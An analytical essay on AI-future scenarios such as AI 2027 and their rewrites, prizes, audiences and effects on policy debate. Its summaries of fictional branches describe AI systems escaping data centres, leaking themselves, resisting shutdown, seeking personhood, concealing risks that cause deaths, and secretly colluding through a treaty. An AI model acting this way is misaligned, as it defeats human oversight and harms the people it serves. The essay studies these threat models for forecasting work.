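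At least five of the six winners argued that AGI would come later, or be less dangerous, than many people in AI safety believed. The 135 entrants may not have leaned the same way, because judges looking for new considerations had good reason to prefer essays that challenged them. Still, Open Philanthropy, which spent heavily on AI safety, gave most of the prize money to people who thought the problem was smaller than it did. FLI's contest could not have produced most of these arguments, because its rules assumed AGI by 2040 and required a happy ending, which gave entrants no reason to estimate the danger.

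When Open Philanthropy announced the winners, it cautioned that its judges did not endorse every argument. In some cases they had rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. It also said that a different panel might reasonably have chosen different winners. Open Philanthropy did not report in the announcement that any judge had revised an estimate. It had already collected the judges' figures for its call for entries, so it could have asked them the same two questions again after they read the essays and published both sets of answers.

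## Rewriting a prominent scenario

Open Philanthropy paid people to challenge its judges' views. The AI Futures Project also sought disagreement with its scenario, *AI 2027*, and suggested that people write their own scenario, branching off "from wherever you think we first start to go wrong".

Branching from an existing scenario takes less work than writing a new one because the writer reuses the characters, the timeline and most of the technical background, but any mistakes in them carry over.

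### How to write a branch scenario

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the original's assumptions. Some are stated outright. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. Others are easy to miss because they are things that do not happen, such as a stock market crash.
2. Choose one or two assumptions to change, and tell the reader which.
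3. Keep the rest as they are, even those that seem wrong.
4. Work out what follows, one event at a time.
5. Say which differences follow from the changes and which come from the writer's own taste.

Changing only one part of a scenario takes some restraint. A writer who finds the original too fast and too centered on the United States will want to change both. If the new story then ends differently, readers can't tell which change caused it.

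A writer can test the last step by asking whether an event in the new story would fit just as well in the old one. For example, if the writer gives OpenBrain a close rival and the president then turns out to be unusually wise, readers should not credit competition for his wisdom, because he could have been just as wise with one company to regulate.

### The prize for alternative scenarios

On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, $100 for finding an error, and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about a forecast important enough that they would have written a substantially different story. Its examples of scenarios that would qualify are three that predate the offer, including *AI and Leviathan* and *A History of The Future*, so a writer evidently does not have to reuse OpenBrain or its rivals.

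The sponsor pays the same bounty to every writer who meets the standard, however many do, which makes the offer more attractive than a contest with a small chance of a large prize. For a 6,000-word scenario, the bounty comes to about 42 cents a word. But the sponsor alone judges quality and pays as much for the tenth story about an American race with China as for the first story about anything else. A sponsor who wanted more range could pay more for scenarios that change an assumption nobody has changed yet.

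It is unclear how many people entered or whether anyone was paid. The scenario's front page, updated in November 2025, still described the prizes as a plan. A few weeks after launch, the AI Futures Project had welcomed Yitzi's timeline as just the kind of response it hoped for, but did not mention a prize. The *Sitemap* for the project's blog lists 17 posts from 2025, and none of the titles announces a winner. The project may have paid people privately, but publishing the accepted scenarios would have shown other writers what standard they had to reach.

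The project reports two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not become a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He stands to win $100 or lose $800, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89 per cent sure of winning.

The AI Futures Project found that most of the bets people offered it depended on whether AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027 or 2028. It asked instead for conditional bets on what would happen if AI did. A branch scenario contains many conditional claims, and a sponsor could ask each writer to pick two or three for people to bet on.

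### Yitzi's political branch

Yitzi says *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* differs from the original mainly in its politics, and the political changes are large. After engineers destroy TSMC's factory, OpenBrain still owns the world's biggest computing cluster, but it can't train a model more than about ten times larger than its existing ones. The president also limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself.

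Researchers who are short of chips can still make better use of the ones they have. In early 2027 the Chinese company DeepCent has a model called A1 that is somewhat better than its best human researcher, and its scientists think they could still make AI about a hundred times more efficient. In *AI 2027*, a system that good at research sets off runaway progress, but in Yitzi's version research only triples in speed, because thousands of copies of A1 think so much alike that they are worth only about ten very fast colleagues.

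That limit is a technical assumption, and the slow ending depends heavily on it. Suppose that ordinary research halves the computation needed for a given result every year, an example the AI Futures Project itself uses. A hundredfold improvement would then take between six and seven years. At triple speed, researchers would need a little over two years. At the speed of Agent-4, which makes a year's progress every week, they would need less than seven weeks, although diminishing returns might slow them sooner.

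Yitzi could have tied the limit to the war. AI research needs experiments that run on chips, so a chip shortage might leave even brilliant researchers with little to do. The slow progress would then follow from the political change. Yitzi instead attributes it to the sameness of A1's copies, which is a second, undeclared change to the scenario.

Some of the political shocks also matter much more than others. The writer Azeem Azhar estimated that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15 to 17 per cent. The AI Futures Project accepted this but replied that the computation that goes into the largest AI models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17 per cent rise in costs sets a company back by only about six weeks. The project thought a full recession might matter more, but expected progress to remain exponential. A trade war alone would therefore change the story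 very little, and Yitzi's delay of years depends on the loss of the factory.

### Why a single story leaves out shocks

The AI Futures Project's reply to Yitzi includes a table with an illustrative 30 per cent chance each for a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. With the three treated as independent, the table shows why careful authors still write stories without any shocks.

| Number of shocks | Chance | Number of different stories | Chance of each story |
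|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 1 | 34% |
| One | 44% | 3 | 15% |
| Two | 19% | 3 | 6% |
| Three | 3% | 1 | 3% |

The most likely number of shocks is one, with a probability of 44 per cent, but that probability is divided among three stories. The story with no shocks is therefore the most likely single story, although it is wrong about two times in three.

Max Harms made the same point in a response to *AI 2027* that MIRI published in April 2025. He compared the scenario's method of repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step to the way people plan building projects that then overrun. He wrote that adding a few strange events would make the story's strangeness more realistic but its details less so, because those particular events probably wouldn't happen. He also thought that surprises could slow AI more than they could speed it up.

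The most likely date and the average date can be far apart. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a crash and serious unrest would each delay AI by one year, and a war would delay it by three. The most likely delay is still zero, but the median is one year and the average is 18 months. An author could honestly publish any of the three resulting dates, but should say which one it is.

Real shocks are correlated. Suppose a war over Taiwan has an 80 per cent chance of causing a market crash, and each shock still has a 30 per cent chance overall. The chance of at least one shock then falls from 66 to about 55 per cent, because the war and the crash tend to happen together. The chance of all three rises from under 3 to about 7 per cent. Yitzi's story is more plausible on these figures, though still unlikely.

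A sponsor with a small budget could commission three short branches, each adding one shock to the same original. On the independent figures, the original and its three branches would cover 78 per cent of the possibilities. Yitzi's timeline is a better read than three cautious variations would be, but despite its many upheavals it covers only 3 per cent.

### Several companies and an AI that resists

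By the end of 2025 in Yitzi's story, most AI companies have closed or are in severe financial trouble. In contrast, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from its author Steven's observation that several American companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Yitzi had departed from the original timeline almost at its beginning, so readers could soon see that events had not followed Yitzi's version.

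Steven makes two main changes. He gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which begin 2027 only a month behind. He also changes how Agent-4, the misaligned AI, responds to being stopped: it offers little resistance in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but here it does not "go down without a fight". He acknowledges three smaller changes: alignment is slightly easier, the US government is somewhat more competent, and AI is better at manipulating people. He keeps the dates because changing too much at once would make the analysis less clear.

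The companies rush their products to market. A NeuroMorph model updates the software that dispenses drugs in a hospital network, removes a safety check to save time, and causes four deaths. It knew the risk and did not tell anyone. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and allies with DeepCent's AI. Elara-3, the aligned AI made by Elaris, helps to expose Agent-4, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

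Agent-4 then leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen, including Russia, Brazil and India, start using it. After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre, the rival AIs negotiate a settlement. Elara-3 looks after Earth and a quarter of space on behalf of the US and its allies, and the two misaligned AIs take the other three-quarters. The AIs jointly design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce a public treaty and, secretly, their own deal.

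Steven is open about why he chose these events. He attributes the early release of dangerous products to competition, since each company needs revenue to keep up. The resulting deaths prepare the public and the government to act when evidence against Agent-4 appears. But he says Elaris succeeds at alignment partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. He also says the treaty could easily have failed, and he chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to work out.

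The effects of the two main changes are hard to separate in a single story. The changes allow four combinations, and *AI 2027* and Steven's scenario cover two of them. In a third, OpenBrain has no close rival but Agent-4 still resists. People would probably do much worse in that story, because nobody would have Elara-3 to test Agent-4 or bargain with it. In the fourth, rivals are close but Agent-4 accepts being shut down. Even a page on each of the third and fourth stories would help readers see which change produces the settlement.

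Competition does not necessarily make AI safer. Suppose each company has a 20 per cent chance of aligning its AI. Going from one company to three independent ones raises the chance of at least one aligned system from 20 to 49 per cent, but it also raises the chance of at least one misaligned system from 80 to 99 per cent. Companies that use similar methods will also tend to fail together, which reduces the benefit of having several.

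Competition therefore helps only if an aligned AI can hold off a misaligned one. Steven thinks an aligned AI has the advantages of telling the truth and having people on its side. A misaligned AI can break laws and attack wherever attack is easier than defence. In his story, the aligned side wins part of the universe with the help of most of the world's computing power, so the result depends on America's stock of chips as well as Elara-3's honesty.

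One commenter thought Steven overestimated how much the four deaths would matter. The commenter argued that people would forget them after a day in the news, and that it might take about 10,000 deaths to change policy. Without early outrage over the deaths, the government might have responded too slowly to the evidence against Agent-4 to make a difference. The objection is useful because it concerns a single event, so Steven could test it by removing that event and seeing how much of the story still holds.

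Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar things often happen in the project's role-playing exercises. He also conceded that the slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". The AI researcher Wei Dai had raised this objection soon after *AI 2027* came out. At the time Kokotajlo called it a good one but said he had left the story alone because Agent-4 might be poor at corporate politics, or people might lock its memory before it could react.

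### Max Harms's month-by-month response

Harms went through *AI 2027* one period at a time and wrote down what he expected instead. He agreed fully with its account of mid-2025 and late 2026. For other periods, his criticisms gradually turned into descriptions of alternative events, which together form a rough scenario.

In this version, several American labs stay within about two months of one another, partly because employees move between them and talk at parties. China prefers stealing ideas to risking its spies on the theft of a whole model. By August 2027 it has combined its companies' efforts, may be level with or ahead of the US, and has quite possibly blockaded Taiwan. Companies keep releasing their best models to attract investors and staff, but most people find reasons to believe that AI will never amount to much.

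Agent-4 arrives a few months later than in the original. It has read *AI 2027* and knows that people may shut it down, so it escapes from its data centres as a precaution. If people try to shut it down after a scandal, it campaigns to be recognized as a person, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia offer it a home. Steven later used much the same idea, with a different list of countries.

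This format lets readers separate Harms's real disagreements from details added to fill out a story. He could write "full agreement" for a month where he had nothing to add, while a novelist has to fill every month. The format is also quick to produce, so a sponsor could collect 20 such responses for the cost of one polished scenario and count how many people object to the same month.

Harms's changes do not always fit together into a sequence. He expects the public to dismiss AI as overhyped, but also expects many people to treat AI systems as romantic partners who deserve rights. Both could happen, but a story would have to show how, and which group wins when the two vote. He gives few of his alternatives a probability, so readers also can't tell which he would give up first.

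Harms changes dozens of events in *AI 2027*, but his ending is almost the same. He expects people to lose control of Earth mostly in 2028 instead of late 2027, and calls a difference of that size a quibble. His response is very useful to someone deciding which parts of the scenario to believe, but it barely widens the range of futures under discussion.

### Answers that argue without a story

Other critics responded without writing a scenario of their own. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin described the original as ending by 2030 in either utopia from the American point of view or annihilation for everyone. *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* says that Buterin expects longer timelines and has more faith in people's ability to coordinate and defend themselves, which fits his earlier case for d/acc (defensive acceleration).

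The day after Buterin's response appeared, Kokotajlo reposted it as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and debated it in the comments. According to Shanzson, Kokotajlo accepted that a longer timeline would leave room for more defensive technology and challenged Buterin to write his own version of events. Shanzson then wrote one, inspired by Buterin.

Kokotajlo's challenge was fair, because a defender who wrote a story would have to give dates. In *AI 2027*, the first superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027 and Agent-5 in November, only about eight months later. A government can't refit a country's buildings with better air filters in that time. To finish, it would have to start well before the danger is obvious, or takeoff would have to be slower, and the defender would have to choose one for the scenario.

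Steven's scenario also happens to work through something close to Buterin's proposal to switch off most of the world's AI hardware. To enforce the treaty, countries shut down about 90 per cent of their AI computing power at the start of 2028. Only 13 per cent had been serving customers, so officials can protect many everyday uses. The economy is still disrupted for months, and a finance minister would learn more from this account of the effects than from an argument about the right percentage.

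The writer Steve Newman made an argument that would be easy to turn into a branch. *AI 2027* estimates that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without help from AI, and compresses this into roughly a year. Newman replied that the slowest part of any process limits how much faster the whole can go. If 5 per cent of the work can't be accelerated, five of the hundred years remain, however quickly AI does the rest.

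In a reply that the AI Futures Project endorsed, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that once AI is better than the best people at every research task, no human task can be the bottleneck, though he accepted that a lack of computing power for experiments still could be. A writer could take Newman's 5 per cent, attribute it to experiments, and leave the rest of *AI 2027* unchanged. The story would then run for at least five years, long enough for two American presidential elections and perhaps for some of Buterin's defences.

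*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, challenges much more than one assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly. The AI Futures Project replied with a post, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, and later published one on the common ground between the two views.

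The view that institutions will adopt AI slowly is hard to write as a branch of *AI 2027*, because a month-by-month story suits sudden change much better than gradual change. In a faithful rewrite, most months would bring no news while institutions such as hospitals worked through procurement. A sponsor who collects only rewrites of *AI 2027* will therefore miss gradual futures, even if many experts expect one. A story that follows one hospital or tax office over 20 years would suit such a future better.

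### Do rewrites entrench the original?

One objection to rewrites is that they keep the original's characters, dates and rivalries in circulation. A reader who sees five stories about OpenBrain and DeepCent may conclude that the future must be a race between America and China, and that only the ending is uncertain. The table shows what the main rewrites changed.

| Assumption in *AI 2027* | Yitzi | Steven | Harms |
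|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain is months ahead of its American rivals | Even further ahead | One month ahead | Hardly ahead at all |
| Investment keeps growing | Depression and chip shortage | Unchanged | Some disruption |
| AI greatly accelerates AI research | No more than threefold | Unchanged | Slightly slower |
| Agent-4 does not try to escape | It never exists | It escapes | It escapes |
| The decisive events happen around 2027 | Postponed indefinitely | Unchanged | A few months later |
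| America and China are the main rivals | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

On the six coding questions, *AI 2027* covers eight of the 18 answers. Yitzi adds AI that stays about as capable as people, progress that stalls and a mixed ending. Steven adds control by governments, and Harms adds no new answers. Together they cover 12 answers, while the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, which its team selected from a grid, cover 17. None of the three branches takes place mainly outside the US and China, and none shows steady progress. The objection is therefore correct about the rivalry and the setting, but incorrect that branches can change only the ending.

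Steven's ending is the best evidence for the objection. The middle of his story differs greatly from *AI 2027*, so he was surprised to arrive at an ending close to its slowdown ending. He had tried two others, and both ran into problems. He could not tell whether this reflected "a lack of imagination on my part" or some real feature of such a world, and he admitted taking the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. A writer who had never read the original would have been a better test of whether such a world tends toward that ending.

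Keeping the year 2027 also invites confusion. The AI Futures Project had already had to explain that 2027 was its most likely year at publication, not its median, before Steven's story used the date again. He thought events would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because the speed of takeoff matters more than its date. He may be right, but then he could have avoided the confusion by numbering the months from the first superhuman coder.

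Harms responded to a related fear, that stories about a race may help cause one. He agreed that people should not assume they must race or cannot make binding agreements. But he thought the race ending was much closer to the truth than the slowdown ending, and that showing everyone why racing is a bad strategy could help people stop.

The argument for keeping the original's assumptions is that this makes disagreements exact. Sergey's *LessDoom*, published the day after *AI 2027*, broadly accepts its dates and disputes two points. Harms, Steven and the original authors all accept that AI will speed up its own development, but they differ on how far ahead the leading company will be, which anyone can check as the companies release their models. By contrast, Buterin and the original authors could argue for years about whether people are good at defending themselves without agreeing on what would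 settle it.

Even a precise disagreement may not matter much. The AI Futures Project replied to Harms that most industries have a leader, and that even a small lead becomes a large gap in ability when progress is very fast. At Agent-4's speed, one month equals about four years of ordinary research. If so, shortening the lead from several months to one matters less than it seems, unless the companies merge or one steals from another, as happens in Steven's version.

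Many of the rewrites also come from people close to the original. David Abecassis, who had contributed ideas to *AI 2027*, wrote an alternative branch, and co-author Romeo Dean wrote the story of a 2032 takeoff. Steven wrote his scenario in MATS, a research training programme, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing its events. MATS's *AI Futures Project* page lists four of the original authors as mentors and proposes writing scenarios that branch off *AI 2027* with important variables changed.

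*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a chief executive seizing power alone, which happens in neither ending of *AI 2027*. In one ending the AIs escape everyone's control, and in the other the head of OpenBrain has to share power with the government. Kastner wrote his scenario to fill this gap, which someone who knew the original less well might not have noticed.

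The original authors are good supervisors for this work because they know where their own story is weak. But if their students reach similar endings, that is only weak evidence about the real future. Yitzi, Harms and Shanzson worked outside the programme, so a sponsor should give more weight to agreement between them. Within a programme, a mentor could give two students the same changes to the scenario and keep them from seeing each other's drafts until both had finished.

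A sponsor can get much of the exactness without the repetition by limiting how much each writer takes from the original. The rules could let a branch keep the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but require it to follow a country, company or ministry that the original barely mentions. In Steven's story, for instance, India's government is one of those that adopt Agent-4, but readers never learn who in Delhi made that decision or who opposed it.

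The procedure could also work for scenarios that don't involve OpenBrain. In 2026 Citrini Research, which writes for investors, published a scenario of an economic crisis caused by AI. A branch could keep the scenario's technology and job losses and change only how quickly the government replaces lost wages. If the crisis still happened with generous payments from the first month, a finance ministry would learn that it needed a different remedy.

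## Finding out whether discussion changed

*AI 2027* prompted several people to write their own scenarios, but most of these kept the same rivals and many kept the same dates. Other writers' use of it therefore does not mean that people now discuss a wider range of futures. Sponsors who want to know what their work achieved need to distinguish four results.

| Result | What the sponsor needs to show | Common mistake |
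|---|---|---|
| Publication | A dated copy that anyone can read | Treating a finished report as a success in itself |
| Reach | How many people saw it, where, and by what date | Counting a visit as a reading |
| Use | A named person or body that did something with it | Assuming that the user agreed with it |
| A shift in discussion | A change in the mix of futures people talk about, beyond what would have happened anyway | Taking credit for a change that something else caused |

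Annual reports tend to combine measures of output, reach and influence. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* lists 20 articles, more than 184,000 viewers on social platforms and an influence on regulation in a single summary. The claim about regulation is the most useful because outsiders can check it. The group says that specific recommendations went into the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and anyone could compare the recommendations with the code. But the summary includes no evidence on whether people now consider AI futures that they used to ignore.

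### Audience figures

The AI Futures Project reported its own audience figures for *AI 2027* a few weeks after releasing it in April 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has not published a total for *Imagine A World*, its podcast about the contest winners, but one podcast hosting site displays play counts.

| Item | Audience | When and where |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* website | Almost a million visitors | First few weeks |
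| Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander | 166,000 viewers | First few weeks |
| Episode on *Peace Through Prophecy* | 241 plays | One host, at least a year after release |
| Episode on *To Light* | 78 plays | Same host, about two years after release |
| Episode on *Crossing Points* | 56 plays | Same host, about two years after release |
| Episode on *Core Central* | 33 plays | Same host, at least a year after release |

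The visitor count for the *AI 2027* site includes people who left after ten seconds as well as those who read both endings. If only one visitor in 20 finished the story, about 50,000 people did, which would still be a large audience for a long forecast. The count leaves out people who came across the story elsewhere. One YouTube host's page-by-page recap drew 575 comments, and the story's authors appeared on programmes as different as the New York Times' *Hard Fork* and Glenn Beck's show.

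The podcast figures, by contrast, are too low, because the host counts only its own plays and most people listen through other apps. The real audience could be many times larger. The figures are more useful for comparing episodes. The episode with 241 plays appeared on FLI's main podcast feed, while the other three appeared on a separate feed for the series and averaged 56 plays. The episodes also differ in subject and date, but a sponsor with an established audience should probably publish to that audience first. FLI's newsletter alone has more than 70,000 subscribers.

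Foresight, FLI and the Centre for Future Generations do not appear to have published visitor numbers for AI Pathways, *Tomorrow's AI* or the Centre's five scenarios. These numbers matter least for the Centre, which wrote for officials and briefed some of them in person, so a few readers who work on AI policy may be more valuable to it than thousands of casual visitors. They matter more for *Tomorrow's AI*, which asks the public which path humanity should take. FLI could easily publish how many people answered and what they chose.

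### The Future of Life Institute's four aims

FLI stated four aims for its 2022 contest, so outsiders can judge the contest by FLI's own standards.

The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest was meant to make people think more positively about the future. Some of the Cambridge team said it had this effect on them, and Mako Yass said in his interview with the institute that worldbuilding had turned out to be "really useful" for making ambitious projects feel possible. But a contest for hopeful futures attracts people who are already hopeful. Yass was already designing games about brokering peace, and Jackson Wagner said he had always been hopeful about civilization's long-term future. Even after taking part, Vanessa Hanschke, one of the creators of *Crossing Points*, told the institute that she struggled to imagine AI overcoming most of today's problems of accessibility and inclusion.

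Changing the minds of people who did not enter the contest was bound to be harder. The Future of Life Institute said in its launch post that it was still debating how to influence attitudes on a larger scale, perhaps through films based on the winning worlds or short stories in major publications. The podcast that followed would have needed a far bigger audience on other platforms to do this.

FLI also wanted ideas for policy. To support this aim, it claimed that several of its current policy initiatives "were born" at its 2019 summit, but the launch post doesn't name them. The best example, from Anthony Aguirre, is AI assistants with a legal duty to their users, but a participant may have had that idea before the summit. Notes from the summit could settle this if they showed what people proposed on the first and last days.

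FLI does not seem to have named any policy that it took from a 2022 entry. Such a claim would be hard to prove, because most of the institutions in the winning worlds were already familiar. If FLI campaigned for an international AI laboratory, for example, it could have got the idea from many places. Wagner's entry would be a much more likely source if FLI campaigned for a treaty limiting how fast each country's economy may grow.

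The evidence on new collaborators is mixed. About half the winning teams came from outside FLI's usual network, but winning did not in itself make them collaborators. The teams also formed through existing friendships and workplaces. Wagner found the contest on a forum for effective altruists, and two members of the Cambridge team told FLI that the team's two research centres share a building. The *Crossing Points* researchers brought in Nicol Ogston, a British civil servant, because they needed somebody who understood politics. FLI might not otherwise have made contact with someone like him.

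The forum copy of FLI's launch post lists eight later posts and comments that link to it, the last from February 2023. All eight are on the same forum or its sister site, where people already discuss AI risk. The list can't include links from other websites, so it understates the attention the contest received. A better measure would be how many of the 352 entrants FLI later hired, funded or consulted, but only FLI could supply that number.

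The last aim was better messaging, with hopeful material alongside the warnings. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now includes both on its web page on futures. It published *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* in February 2024, and *AI Vs Cancer* and a *Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. This mix fits the aim, but FLI might have published the same things without the contest. A message that used a detail from a winning world and credited its author would be better evidence of the contest's influence.

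### Who used the scenarios

The most powerful known reader of *AI 2027* is JD Vance, the US vice president. On 15 May 2025 the New York Times published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), the columnist Douthat's conversation with Kokotajlo. Six days later Douthat released *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), in which Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on".

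Vance read the paper but may not have reached the conclusion its authors wanted. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, uses the interview as an example of how people received the scenario. Gyges argues that readers broadly took it as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. One interview can't establish what most readers thought. But if Gyges is right, the scenario gave some readers a reason to race, even though it shows racing leading to disaster. A sponsor who keeps a record of users should therefore include what each one concluded.

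In January 2026 a member of the British House of Lords also cited the scenario, asking how the government was preparing for "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. This is firm evidence that the scenario was used in Parliament but weak evidence that it had influence, because the question was about preparation and coordination in general and would make sense without the scenario.

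Forecasters at FutureSearch did more with *AI 2027*. They met two of its authors, studied their models and adapted them to make their own estimates of when superhuman coders would arrive. They expected this to take longer than the authors did, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The authors had asked for this kind of detailed disagreement. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, lists the scenario among its resources as a tool for strategic planning. The listing shows that the scenario spread beyond AI circles, but it doesn't show whether any personnel manager changed a plan.

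The clearest evidence of influence comes from funders who explain their grants. Astral Codex Ten said it funded the Centre for Future Generations because it was encouraged by the American reception of *AI 2027* and the Centre was producing similar scenarios in Europe. *AI 2027* therefore helped another scenario project get funding. It can't have inspired the Centre's original set, which the team had begun eight months before *AI 2027* came out.

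The AI Futures Project's fundraising page lists favourable reactions, including praise from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the policy writer Dean Ball. An organization raising money will naturally choose its best reviews. Ball's praise is still stronger evidence than the others' because his views, unlike theirs, are not close to the project's, so he had less reason to like the scenario.

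Most people who borrow an idea never say so. A researcher can sometimes trace the borrowing by looking for unusual details, and mistakes are the most useful. If a scenario gives the wrong opening date for a chip factory and a ministry's briefing repeats it, the ministry almost certainly took the date from the scenario or from somebody's summary of it. A correct date wouldn't show this, because the ministry could have found it elsewhere.

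### Scenarios and the 2026 calls to slow AI

In 2026 several groups and politicians called for governments to delay or prohibit superintelligence. One of these calls, Plan A, came from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Axios reported in July that the plan would slow development, make companies more open about their work, and spread power across more companies and countries. But the project's members were already worried about fast AI development before they wrote *AI 2027*, so their proposal isn't evidence that the scenario persuaded anyone else.

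In Britain, the people making the calls gave other reasons. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Fairfax asked the government on 8 January how it would keep advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, about autonomous systems that may evade human control. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and began by thanking ControlAI, a campaign group, for its support (Hansard, 2026).

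By the end of July, more than 125 British lawmakers were backing ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognize superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, according to Fortune (2026). A former defence secretary also called for a ban in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He compared the danger with nuclear war and cited warnings from leading AI scientists and company heads.

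An intelligence chief, a campaign and a group of scientists are all plausible causes of these calls. Because these causes overlap, the effect of any scenario is harder to isolate. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave ControlAI an interview within weeks of publication, so the campaigners knew the scenario and may have passed on parts of it to lawmakers who never read it.

A researcher could find out more by interviewing, say, 30 of the lawmakers. The first question should be open, such as "What changed your mind about AI?" People who hear the name of a scenario first may credit it out of politeness, or because they half remember it. The researcher could then ask ControlAI which texts it used in its briefings and compare them with the lawmakers' answers.

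Real accidents and attacks involving AI are another rival explanation, but dates rule out some of them. Nothing from the summer of 2026 could have caused the January debates. For later calls, it helps to check what each person had said earlier. An incident in July can't explain why a lawmaker already wanted a moratorium in January, although it may have won the proposal more attention. Judging by the reasons given in Parliament, official warnings and organized lobbying did more to prompt the British calls than any scenario did.

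### Experiments on readers

If scenarios can change public discussion, they should be able to change some people's minds. Most of the available experiments used articles, arguments or talks instead of stories, and their results differ widely.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) mainly tested whether it matters if a text describes AI in human terms, and found little or no effect. In the first half of 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues paid Americans to read about AI and answer questions before and after. One group read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. The 97 people in this group whose answers were counted came away with a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

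The team measured the strength of its evidence with Bayes factors. For safety testing, the Bayes factor was 37, which means that the data were 37 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not. For AI's effect on society, it was about 147,000. Bayes factors don't measure the size of a change, and a tiny change in a very large group could produce a huge Bayes factor.

The packet did not change readers' views on whether users or developers are responsible for harm, or on whether AI will replace human workers. The evidence was inconclusive on whether it changed their views about people losing control of AI, which is surprising for a text about catastrophe. A scenario writer would probably care about that belief most.

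The result on safety testing also needs some caution. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the later questions may have led to gloomier answers regardless of the reading. The other 718 participants answered the same questions after reading neutral articles, so comparing the Doomsday group with them would show how much of the change came from the packet.

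A much larger shift followed a talk and discussion about existential risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. No comparison group heard a different talk, and an audience with a starting median of 50 per cent is hardly typical of the public. Some people may also have given the answer they thought was expected.

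Short written arguments had far less effect when the research group AI Impacts tested them on about 570 people. They raised estimates of existential risk by an average of 1.3 per cent, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary. When the arguments appeared beside counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so an organizer who changes the survey form between rounds could mistake the effect of the form for the effect of a story.

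Only one of these experiments tested a vivid scenario on experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its emotional picture of the near future, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely moved, and Field found no significant difference between the readings. Participants thought most highly of an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. One respondent dismissed a reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

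Field's experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per group. With groups that small, comparing only the final answers of two groups would reliably detect a difference only if it were at least about one point on his five-point scale, and few people change their minds that much in five minutes. His result does suggest that a vivid story has no great advantage with experts.

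Bringing the date closer doesn't seem to help much either. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive at different times. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who expected it soon were not significantly more alarmed and did not demand new policies. This suggests that scenarios relying heavily on an early date may have less effect than intended, though a full story could affect readers differently from a sentence about timing.

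Some critics fear that stories about an AI race will encourage one. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* tested this on 42 people from an online chat channel. About half first imagined being a US president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough in AI, and then everyone estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Imagining the crisis may have made people expect more cooperation, but with about 21 people in each group, a few unusual answers could have produced that result.

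The nearest test of actual stories is an experiment on a different subject, science funding. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), one group spent about six minutes using an AI system to write a story in which the participant has to wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. Another group read a ready-made story about a girl whom a new therapy cured of cancer. A third used the same AI system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

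Without the third group, a researcher could not tell whether people responded to the policy in the story or just enjoyed writing with an AI. The researchers also measured support for funding separately from how close the problem felt. They claim in their subtitle that such stories "make distant policy risks feel close", and a sponsor could easily mistake that feeling for agreement with a policy.

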